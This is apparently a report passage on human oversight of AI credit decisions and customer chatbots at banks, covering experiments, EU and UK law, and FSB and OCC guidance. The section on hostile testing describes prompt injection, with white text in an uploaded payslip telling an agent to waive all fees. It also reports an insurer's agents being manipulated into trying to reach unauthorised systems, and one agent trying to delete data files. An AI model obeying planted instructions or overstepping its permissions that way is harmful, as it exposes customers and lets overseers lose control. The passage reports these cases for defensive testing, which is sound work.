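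In an experiment, 1,411 professionals, half from banking and half from human resources, each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 474 of them to receive advice from a fair model, 477 to receive advice from a generic one, and 460 to decide alone. The professionals earned more if the applicants they picked performed better. The researchers told those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

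Professionals given the generic model still followed it as often as others followed the fair model. Professionals who worked alone favoured women over men. Those with the fair model showed no such preference, and those with the generic model favoured men. The generic model also made professionals less likely to choose Italian applicants, and the fair model did not remove the nationality bias.

Even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, and as a group they earned no more than the people who worked alone. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main fault as algorithm aversion. But the advice still shifted the results, so reviewers can reject much of a discriminatory system's advice and still discriminate in the same direction.

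EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right, although choosing between two strangers on a screen is very different from real lending, where loan officers have policies to follow and can ask questions. Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that having policies and being able to ask questions might not help much, since they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and complained that they rarely found out whether a decision had been right.

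### When overrides help and when they do harm

A reviewer who corrects some mistakes can still make the results worse by overturning decisions that were right. The change in the number of correct decisions is

net gain = (wrong decisions × share corrected) − (right decisions × share overturned)

Suppose a credit model decides 10,000 applications and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers correct 60% of the mistakes, or 300 cases. If they also overturn 4% of the 9,500 right decisions, they create 380 new mistakes, and the total rises from 500 to 580. If they overturn only 2%, the total falls to 390. Reviewers of a fairly accurate model therefore have to be much more careful about changing right decisions than about missing wrong ones, because there are so many more right decisions.

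An older field experiment shows where lenders' own judgement can help. In *Machine + Man* (2019), published the next year as *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta studied 428 companies that supply goods to other businesses on credit. The companies used a neural network, run by a firm called Credit2B, that gave each customer a credit score and a recommended credit line. In December 2018 the researchers gave a random half of the companies a slider to move each customer's recommended credit line up or down to reflect "your expertise and private information".

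Lenders who had the slider increased their departures from the model by 18% more than the control group did, without increasing their total lending. They made many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, late payment in their portfolios improved by 13% more than in the control group.

Nearly all of this improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, on which the model presumably had little data. Lenders' notes give an idea of the information that people had and the model lacked. One customer, for example, had promised to pay eventually because the lender had given it generous terms from the start. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts.

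Lenders with the slider did worse on late payment than those without it when many suppliers were competing for the customer. Their overall sales orders also grew much faster, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. A supplier is entitled to do that, but a bank should be more worried, because a loan officer with a sales target might take the same risk with a household that can't afford the debt.

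The experiment covered short-term credit between businesses, lasted only a few months and used a model that is now old. The researchers also did not register in advance which groups of borrowers they would compare, although a separate statistical method picked out similar groups. The results are much better evidence about the kind of knowledge that makes an override useful than about how large the benefit would be at a bank today.

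In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans underwritten by people. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, human underwriters performed much worse, while the algorithm's performance stayed fairly steady.

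This casts doubt on the common view that people should handle the difficult cases. But HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studies the internet and society, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Both findings can be true if cases are difficult for different reasons. The plumber's application is difficult because it lacks a fact that a person can find. Another application may contain all the facts but be hard to judge because it combines a high income with a short credit history and three recent loans. A person has no obvious advantage in judging that application, and may be tempted to approve the loan to please the dealer or meet a target. In the car loan experiment, the gap was wider at thresholds where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

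In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied small-business lending at a financial technology company in China, where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when a decision drew on soft information, knowledge that is hard to put into a database, such as an impression of how well the owner runs the shop. They added less when their own incentives interfered.

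### Making reviewers better

Reviewers may make better decisions if the bank tells them that disagreeing with the system is part of their job. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to question AI recommendations. In some cases both lenders and borrowers were better off. The instruction is easy to give, but it has to encourage reviewers to criticize the reasoning. A target such as "override at least 5% of cases" would produce overrides even when nothing was wrong.

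The bank can also require that the reason for an override rest on information that was not available to the model. "Customer supplied tax returns" would be acceptable, but "seems trustworthy" would not. This rule would permit most of the overrides that helped in the slider experiment. It would need an exception for obvious errors, such as a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name.

The bank can test whether reviewers notice errors. Each month it could add 100 made-up applications to the queue, half of them with a known mistake in the model's decision. If reviewers corrected 30 of the 50 mistakes and overturned two of the 50 right decisions, the two rates in the override formula would be 60% and 4%. Both rates would be hard to measure on real applications, because the bank never learns whether a customer it refused would have repaid.

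Banks can also have reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's. Reviewers then can't just copy the model's decision, and the bank learns how often the two differ. This takes longer, and it doesn't guarantee a neutral decision, since the professionals who worked without AI in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had their own preferences.

### Reviews that customers ask for

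A customer who asks for a review gives the reviewer a useful reason to look at that case. But customers ask only when they suspect a mistake in a decision that went against them, so those who are given loans they can't afford almost never complain at the time.

In *Credit where credit is due*, FCA researchers Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better explanation helps people recognise a wrong refusal. They recruited 8,860 UK adults and showed each five invented credit applications with their outcomes. Participants imagined being the applicant and decided whether to accept or challenge each result. They were paid for right answers and knew that the algorithm could make mistakes.

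Two of the five decisions were right, and the other three were wrong refusals. In one, the algorithm had recorded a debt collection that never happened. In another, it had relied entirely on a past debt collection and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it had ignored an income of £280,000 and other relevant facts.

The researchers gave each participant one of four explanations at random. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the average for past applicants. The fullest covered the factors the algorithm used, how important each was, and the exact rule behind the decision. The table gives the share of participants who judged each case correctly.

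| Application | Simplest explanation | Fullest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right approval | 96% | 96% |
| Right refusal | 94% | 94% |
| Wrong data | 92% | 92% |
| Relied on one factor | 77% | 59% |
| Ignored relevant facts | 51% | 31% |
| All five | 82% | 75% |

The fuller explanation made people worse at noticing faults in the algorithm's reasoning. It also made them more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (76% felt able to, compared with 72% of those who saw the simplest version). Belton and colleagues suggest that the extra information may make the error harder to spot, or that people who can see the rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense.

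The study simplified the algorithm and the applicants, so the percentages would be different at a real bank. They would probably be lower, because real customers aren't paid to find mistakes or warned that there may be one. The participants were customers, not bank staff, but a junior reviewer with a rule on the screen could easily make the same error of checking only that the software applied the rule.

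Banks can act on this and still give explanations. A refusal letter could list the main facts the bank relied on, give a simple way to correct them, and include the question "Is there anything important about your finances that we have left out?" The bank should then test the letter on real customers and measure how many mistakes they catch, since asking them whether it helped would give a misleading answer.

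### The legal right to human intervention

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

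The word "solely" could let a bank avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines adopted in 2018. They expect the person involved to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main private credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and the agency refused to give details. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

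The ruling makes it risky for a bank to treat a final human signature as proof that a person made the decision. If employees follow the score in 998 of 1,000 refusals, the bank will find it hard to argue that they do much more than pass it on. They may agree so often because the score is good, but the bank needs evidence that they examined the cases. The test applications described above would help provide that evidence.

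In February 2025 the same court ruled on what a company must explain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court decided that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The FCA's experiment suggests that such an account is good for customers as well as easier to read.

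Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it in February 2026. The old rule prohibited significant decisions made solely by software, with exceptions, while the new one generally permits them but keeps strict limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The bank must tell customers about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", which is close to the test in the EU guidelines.

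The change makes little practical difference to a British customer whose credit card application is refused by software, because banks could already rely on the exception for contracts. It matters more where no contract was being considered. In both places, the right mostly helps after the decision has been made, so a customer who accepts the refusal and goes to a more expensive lender gets no benefit from it.

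### Oversight of credit scoring under the AI Act

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI that detects financial fraud is exempt.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop it from running. The bank that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A bank that builds its own credit model has both sets of duties.

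The Act doesn't require a person to approve each credit decision. Oversight measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a bank could plausibly combine review of borderline cases with sampling and a stop button. This flexibility is sensible, but it allows a bank to do everything the article lists and still have reviewers who notice very little.

The Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system. That awareness may not be enough. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the generic model could lead them to discriminate, but it still influenced them. Before December 2027, banks would do better to measure which errors their reviewers catch than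 to add a warning to their training materials.

### Is ordinary marketing covered?

According to the 2018 guidelines, targeted advertising will often fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because it has no legal or similarly significant effect on the customer. A banner for travel insurance, for example, has no effect comparable to being refused a loan. The Data (Use and Access) Act uses much the same threshold in Britain.

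The guidelines make an exception that closely fits the card-offer model. Advertising may have a significant effect if it exploits what a company knows about people's vulnerabilities. The guidelines give the example of someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans, takes out the loans and gets further into debt. So a bank that repeatedly shows expensive credit to customers who are always overdrawn may be making decisions that Article 22 covers, even though each decision is only a choice of banner. The guidelines are not law, and a bank could argue that its customers remain free to ignore the offer.

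It is much less clear that the law would cover a customer who never saw a hardship message. The bank didn't refuse her anything, and she could have rung to ask for help. But if the missed repayments damaged her credit record, the effect on her was at least as serious as being turned down for a card.

Under the GDPR and its British version, customers have the right to object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, and the bank must then stop using it that way. This is simpler than a review because no one has to decide whether the offer was a mistake. The bank should make sure that the opt-out doesn't also stop fraud alerts and repayment help.

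The AI Act's duties for credit scoring also don't cover most marketing, because propensity models don't predict repayment. But the duties may still apply to the model behind the earlier example of a rule that bars offers to anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 8%. That model evaluates creditworthiness, even if the bank regards it as marketing software.

The Act separately bans AI that exploits people's social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. This ban has applied to marketing as well as lending since February 2025. It would cover only severe cases, and it gives customers no right to have a person review a particular message.

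### The regulators' disagreement in May 2026

European and British officials took different positions on case review in the same month. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the EU, wanted more of it. In an interview reported in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, said that people should check the results when banks use AI for credit assessments. She wanted checks at many points in a chain of AI processes, not only at the end. Her colleague Alain Otaegui said that banks should keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop" even for tasks they can highly automate, such as verifying customers' identities.

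The same month, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, thought it more important to retain overall accountability. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave her reasons in a speech at the end of June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She argued that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a human in the loop for all of their actions "is unlikely to be realistic". She suggested that more sophisticated governance and accountability may be needed. The FSB had opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI on 10 June.

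Banks had said much the same at the Bank of England's roundtables in late 2025, reporting that agents were putting the idea of a human in the loop under strain. In June 2026, a working group of the Bank's AI Consortium, which brings together people from finance, technology and universities, still included the idea in its approach to explaining generative AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) lists it as one of several features, alongside adversarial testing and records of decisions that an auditor can check.

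The two sides were partly discussing different kinds of decisions. Merkeviciute's example was a credit assessment, which can wait for a person to review it. Breeden was discussing agents that trade and make payments, which are meant to act without waiting. Neither side proposed that an employee approve every message in a banking app.

For credit decisions, the EBA's preference for several checks makes sense. Suppose one AI tool reads an applicant's payslip, a second estimates her spare income and a third scores her. If the first tool reads £2,400 as £240, anyone who compares the payslip with the figure will notice within seconds. But a reviewer at the end of the chain sees a low income and a low score, which are consistent and so give no sign of the error.

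Several checks provide less protection than they seem to if the reviewers rely on one another. If three reviewers work independently and each catches half of the errors, one error in eight gets past all of them, but half get through if the second and third reviewers assume that the first has done the job. The British officials emphasise accountability for the result, which gives someone a reason to find out whether the reviewers are working independently.

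Both approaches also need staff, and banks plan to employ fewer people in the departments that do this work. Standard Chartered said in May that it would cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030, and HSBC was considering about 20,000 job cuts because it expected AI to let it shrink its middle and back offices. If the bank in the earlier example reduced its 20 credit reviewers to 12 and still sent them all 600 daily refusals, they would have nine minutes for each case instead of 15, and would probably not ask the plumber for his tax returns.

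## Approving chatbots and AI agents that deal with customers

A generative chatbot writes a new answer each time, whereas a credit model produces a number and a next-best-action system picks from messages staff have already written. An AI agent can also act, for example by refunding a fee or moving a payment date. Finance firms are adopting agents quickly. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of respondents from the sector were using them, including 29% who were only running pilots (reported in Khaleej Times, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026).

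### What changes when software writes or acts

Commonwealth Bank launched its customer chatbot, Ceba, in January 2018 to help with more than 200 banking tasks, such as activating a card. If each task had one prepared answer, a reviewer spending ten minutes on each could read them all in about 33 hours. A reviewer cannot do this for a chatbot that composes its own sentences, because there is no complete list of answers to read. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change the answer substantially, according to the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (consultation draft, June 2026).

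Agents add the problem of accumulating errors. If an agent needs *n* steps to finish a task, and gets each one right with probability *p* regardless of the others, then

P(every step is right) = *p*ⁿ

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of eight steps right, it will make an error in about one task in 13, and this may happen before any employee checks its work. An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way, such as by opening ten other customers' records to find the one it needs. Testers therefore have to examine the steps as well as the result.

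Banks often rent generative models from technology companies, which may change them, so a chatbot that passed its tests in March may answer differently in April even if the bank's staff changed nothing. As with other vendor updates, the bank needs notice and time to repeat its tests. It can also ask for a contract that fixes the model's version. The bank should run the same tests when its own staff edit the agent's standing instructions or connect it to another tool. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning from the FSB's final report that new tools and prompts can change what agents do.

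### Permitted tasks and test conversations

A pre-launch review starts with a list of the only tasks the agent may perform. An entry on fees should specify which fees the agent may explain, which records it may read, what it may change and when an employee takes over. "Help customers with fees" is too vague, because it could include recommending a loan to a customer who keeps paying overdraft fees.

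Testers then write test conversations for each task. A useful set includes ordinary questions from past chats, questions the chatbot should decline to answer, and messages from customers in financial trouble who never use the word "hardship". Testers should ask each question several times in different words, because the chatbot may answer one version well by chance.

As with samples of individual decisions, finding no errors in a test does not prove that a chatbot makes none. If it makes no serious errors in 3,000 realistic test conversations, it could still plausibly make up to 20 a day when handling 20,000 conversations daily. The committee should decide before the test whether it can accept that error rate, because a clean result will look like proof of safety.

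Marking 3,000 conversations at four minutes each takes 200 hours, so a bank may use a second AI model to mark them and have experts check a sample. The bank should look closely at the harmful answers in that sample. Suppose experts find 20 harmful answers among 300, and the AI marker finds only eight of these but agrees with the experts on the other 280. It would then agree with the experts on 96% of answers while missing most of the harmful ones.

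Reviewers should also test the system the chatbot would replace. The FSB's draft describes a large bank that built a machine learning model for its trading business, found that it did not consistently outperform the existing model, and postponed its deployment. A search page with correct answers may serve customers better than a chatbot that is usually right.

### Hostile testing

In hostile testing, often called red-teaming, staff try to make the system break its rules. A tester might pose as a bank employee, claim that a branch manager has already promised a refund, or ask for the same refund 20 times. Some of these tactics resemble what honest but upset customers do, so the testing is useful even if the bank expects few attacks.

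Prompt injection is harder to spot. An attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, an uploaded payslip might contain an instruction in white text to waive every fee on the account. An employee who opens the payslip later would not see the instruction against the white page.

The FSB's final report includes a case from a large life insurer. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files. It found these problems before they could harm customers. The case is a good argument for testing agents with their real tools connected to copies of the bank's systems, because a test of the conversation alone would not have recorded the agents' attempted actions.

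### Checking answers against approved sources

Commonwealth Bank uses a service that checks Ceba's answers. The bank's design may differ, but such services typically start with software that finds passages relevant to the question in the bank's approved documents. The model writes an answer from them. A checker, often another model, then splits the answer into claims and compares each with the passages. If it finds no support for a claim, the software blocks the answer and sends a standard reply or transfers the customer to an employee.

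In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information. The airline's own web page stated the correct rule, so comparing the chatbot's answers with that page should have caught the mistake.

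A committee needs to know what share of wrong answers the checker misses and what share of right answers it blocks. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 answers a day, of which 200 are wrong. A checker that catches 90% of the wrong answers lets 20 through. If it also blocks 3% of the 9,800 right answers, it stops 294 of them, so most of the 474 answers it blocks are right. The product team will want to loosen the checker, and the committee should decide in advance how much the team may loosen it.

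The checker can confirm that an answer matches an approved page, but the page may be out of date or apply to a different account. It also looks for unsupported claims but not omissions. A customer who asks how to avoid late fees may get an accurate answer about setting up automatic payments when he needed to know that the bank can reduce his repayments.

### Banks' claims and other evidence

The existence of Ceba's checking service is weak evidence of how well it works. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many wrong answers the service catches and misses.

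Bank of America publishes more results for its assistant, Erica. In August 2025 the bank reported over 3 billion interactions since 2018 and said more than 98% of customers found the information they needed. According to the bank, Erica did not use generative AI at the time, so these results are weak evidence of how a chatbot that writes its own answers would perform. The 98% figure also depends on how the bank counts customers who give up and phone instead.

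Another Commonwealth Bank system shows why such claims need checking. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, reporting that calls were rising and that the bank was offering staff overtime. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that its assessment had been wrong. Because the union also had an interest in the outcome, the best evidence in the dispute is the bank's admission, which went against its own interest. But the admission concerns workload and does not establish whether the voice bot gave customers good answers.

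No one appears to have published an independent test of Ceba or Erica. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by opening ordinary accounts, asking each chatbot the same 500 questions and having experts mark the answers without knowing which bank they came from.

### Tools, money, hand-over and release

Software outside the model should enforce limits on an agent's actions. An instruction such as "never waive more than $20" is weak protection because hostile users try to get the model to ignore its instructions. If the payment system rejects any waiver above $20, a user who persuades the agent to grant a larger one still won't receive it. The FSB's draft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, requiring human approval for transactions above a set value and denying agents direct access to payment systems.

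Limits also have to cover totals. An agent that can refund up to $20 at a time could refund a customer $60 in three parts. After a faulty update, it could also give $20 to each of 100,000 customers overnight, which would cost the bank $2 million.

The hand-over from chatbot to staff needs its own test. The CFPB warned in 2023 that bank customers could get stuck in loops with chatbots that did not solve their problems. Testers can ask for a person in 20 different ways, at midday and at midnight, and time how long it takes to reach one. They should also check how much of the conversation the employee receives, because some customers will give up if they have to explain again that they have been made redundant.

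For each conversation, the bank should log the text, the passages the software found, the versions of the model and its instructions, every tool the agent used and the name of anyone who approved an action. The FSB's draft also suggests watching for agents that query more databases or customer records than a task needs.

A bank can release an agent in stages, gradually expanding what it is allowed to do as well as how many customers use it. Employees might try the agent for a month before customers can ask it questions. The bank could later let it waive fees, and later still let it prepare changes to loans. Each step gives the agent more power, so each needs its own approval.

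### American guidance after SR 26-2

The American agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's announcement of the guidance. They still expect banks to govern these systems through their wider risk management. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complained that this left bankers to work out the details themselves. The agencies also planned to ask the public for information about AI and model risk, but do not appear to have done so by late November.

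Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking banks about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches during routine examinations.

On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees draft documents. This approach suits customer agents much better than SR 26-2's definition of a model, which may exclude simple rules.

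Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists reversibility among the factors examiners may consider, along with a system's autonomy and permissions. The framework has four illustrative tiers. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances, while Tier 4, the lowest, covers tools that people control and that expose no customer or financial data.

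The OCC's supervisory framework for AI creates no new duties for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. It still makes sense for banks to prepare for examiners' questions. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) describes what examiners may look for, including whether the people overseeing a high-consequence system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene.

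### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The FSB's practices address the same issues for financial firms worldwide. DIGIT lists the final 12 practices. Four concern the whole organisation, and eight concern the life of a particular system. The questions in the table show how a bank might apply each practice to an AI agent that deals with customers.

| Practice | Question for the approvers |
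|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | Does the board want software to change customers' accounts? |
| 2. Governance and accountability | Who answers for a wrong refund? |
| 3. AI risk management | Does the inventory list the agent's tools and limits? |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | Can staff still do the agent's work if it stops? |
| 5. Risk assessment | What is the worst it could do to one customer? |
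| 6. Technology selection | Would a fixed menu work as well? |
| 7. Data governance | Are the approved pages correct and current? |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | Can staff reconstruct what the agent did? |
| 9. Performance management | Which test results would stop the launch? |
| 10. Human oversight | Which actions need a person's approval? |
| 11. Cyber and ICT security | Could an uploaded document redirect the agent? |
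| 12. Third-party risk management | What happens when the provider changes its model? |

The practices are not binding. In the June draft, the FSB called them a menu and "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them. The FSB does not supervise banks, so a bank that ignores the practices faces no FSB penalty, but national supervisors may adopt some of them.

The FSB took comments until 22 July. Respondents included banking associations from the United States, Germany and Spain (FSB, 2026). The GFMA (2026), which represents financial markets firms, wanted the practices to remain broad principles. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found them comprehensive and generally clear. The consulting firm RGP complained in its *Response to Consultation* that the draft illustrated AI's benefits with detailed case studies but covered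 most risks in general bullet points.

The FSB published the final report on 15 October 2026 with stronger recommendations on agents. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the FSB cited the comments, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks of agents as reasons. The FSB calls more intensive human oversight critical for higher-risk uses, and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. This goes only a little further than the draft, in which the FSB had already suggested human approval for high-risk actions, but it means approvers can check any agent for specific triggers.

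The FSB also dropped its advice to adapt human resources controls so that they treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final report warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change is sensible because an agent told to reduce complaints about fees may refund every fee in the bank. A new employee would not normally do so, since she would understand what her manager wanted and worry about losing her job. Some staff controls still make sense for agents, such as a separate login for each one and a named supervisor, but a bank can adopt those without assuming that an agent has an employee's judgement.

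### A fee waiver and a repayment plan

The invented bank with five million app users wants an agent to deal with late fees and loan repayments. The committee agrees these limits.

| Action | What the agent may do | Limit set in the bank's software |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a fee | Answer alone | Approved pages only |
| Waive a late fee | Act alone | $20, once a year per customer, $25,000 a day in total |
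| Change a repayment plan | Prepare a proposal | No change until a hardship specialist approves it |
| Offer credit | Nothing | No access to credit products |

The second and third rows differ mostly in how easily a mistake can be reversed. A mistaken waiver costs the bank $20, while a bad repayment plan can leave a customer with a larger debt or cause her to miss payments she could have afforded under a better plan.

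The trigger for approval has to depend on what the agent does, regardless of what it calls the action. If a customer asks to move a payment from the 1st to the 15th, the agent may treat this as a change of date rather than a new repayment plan. The loan system should therefore require approval for any change to the date or amount of a repayment.

A trigger based only on money would also miss some customers who need help. Suppose a man asks the agent to waive a $20 fee and mentions that his employer has cut his hours. The agent can do this, but it should also pass him to the hardship team. Testers can try 100 ways of describing lost income, from "I got laid off" to "things are tight until March". If the agent recognises 90 of them, it needs a backup for the rest, such as handing over any customer who asks for a second waiver within a year.

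Having staff approve the waivers as well would probably make the bank less safe. Suppose five specialists, each working seven and a half hours a day, receive 200 repayment proposals a day, which gives them about 11 minutes for each. If the agent also sent them 1,000 fee waivers a day, they would have less than two minutes per request. Instead, they can check a few dozen of the waivers the next day.

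Before launch, the committee should find out whether specialists notice the requests, understand them and give them real thought.

To test whether specialists notice new proposals, the bank adds made-up ones to the queue at awkward times, such as late on a Friday, and measures how long each one waits. It might require specialists to open 95% of them within four working hours. If nobody answers a proposal in time, it should go to a duty manager. The customer's existing plan stays in force during the wait, so the bank should also pause late fees and collection calls to avoid penalising the customer for the delay.

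How well a specialist understands what they are approving depends largely on the screen. "Approve variation type 2?" gives them almost nothing to judge. A better screen would state that the customer will pay $150 a month instead of $400 for six months, that the unpaid $1,500 will stay on the loan, and that, at 12% a year, it will cost her about $360 in interest if she repays it two years later. The bank can then hide the screen and ask the specialist what the customer will pay, for how long and at what cost. If several specialists get this wrong, the screen needs rewriting.

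The screen should take its figures from the loan system and quote the customer's own words from the chat, because a summary written by the agent would repeat the agent's misunderstanding. Suppose the customer offered $150 a fortnight, which is $325 a month, and the agent recorded $150 a month. The agent's summary would match the proposal, and only the chat would show the mistake.

That mistake is also a good way to test whether specialists approve proposals without checking them, which automation bias makes more likely as the agent's record improves. As with the made-up credit applications described earlier, the bank mixes faulty and sound test proposals into the queue. If specialists stop 36 of 40 faulty ones, they catch 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 96%. Repeating the test each quarter would narrow that range.

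The FSB's draft suggests investigating staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. The time specialists take on each proposal is more revealing than their approval rate. If a specialist approves most proposals within 20 seconds when the chat takes three minutes to read, they are not reading it.

If specialists stop only 20 of the 40 faulty proposals, the committee should not count their approval as a safeguard. It could still let the agent explain and waive fees while specialists draw up repayment plans themselves. It could then test the approval step again once the bank has improved the screen or hired more people.
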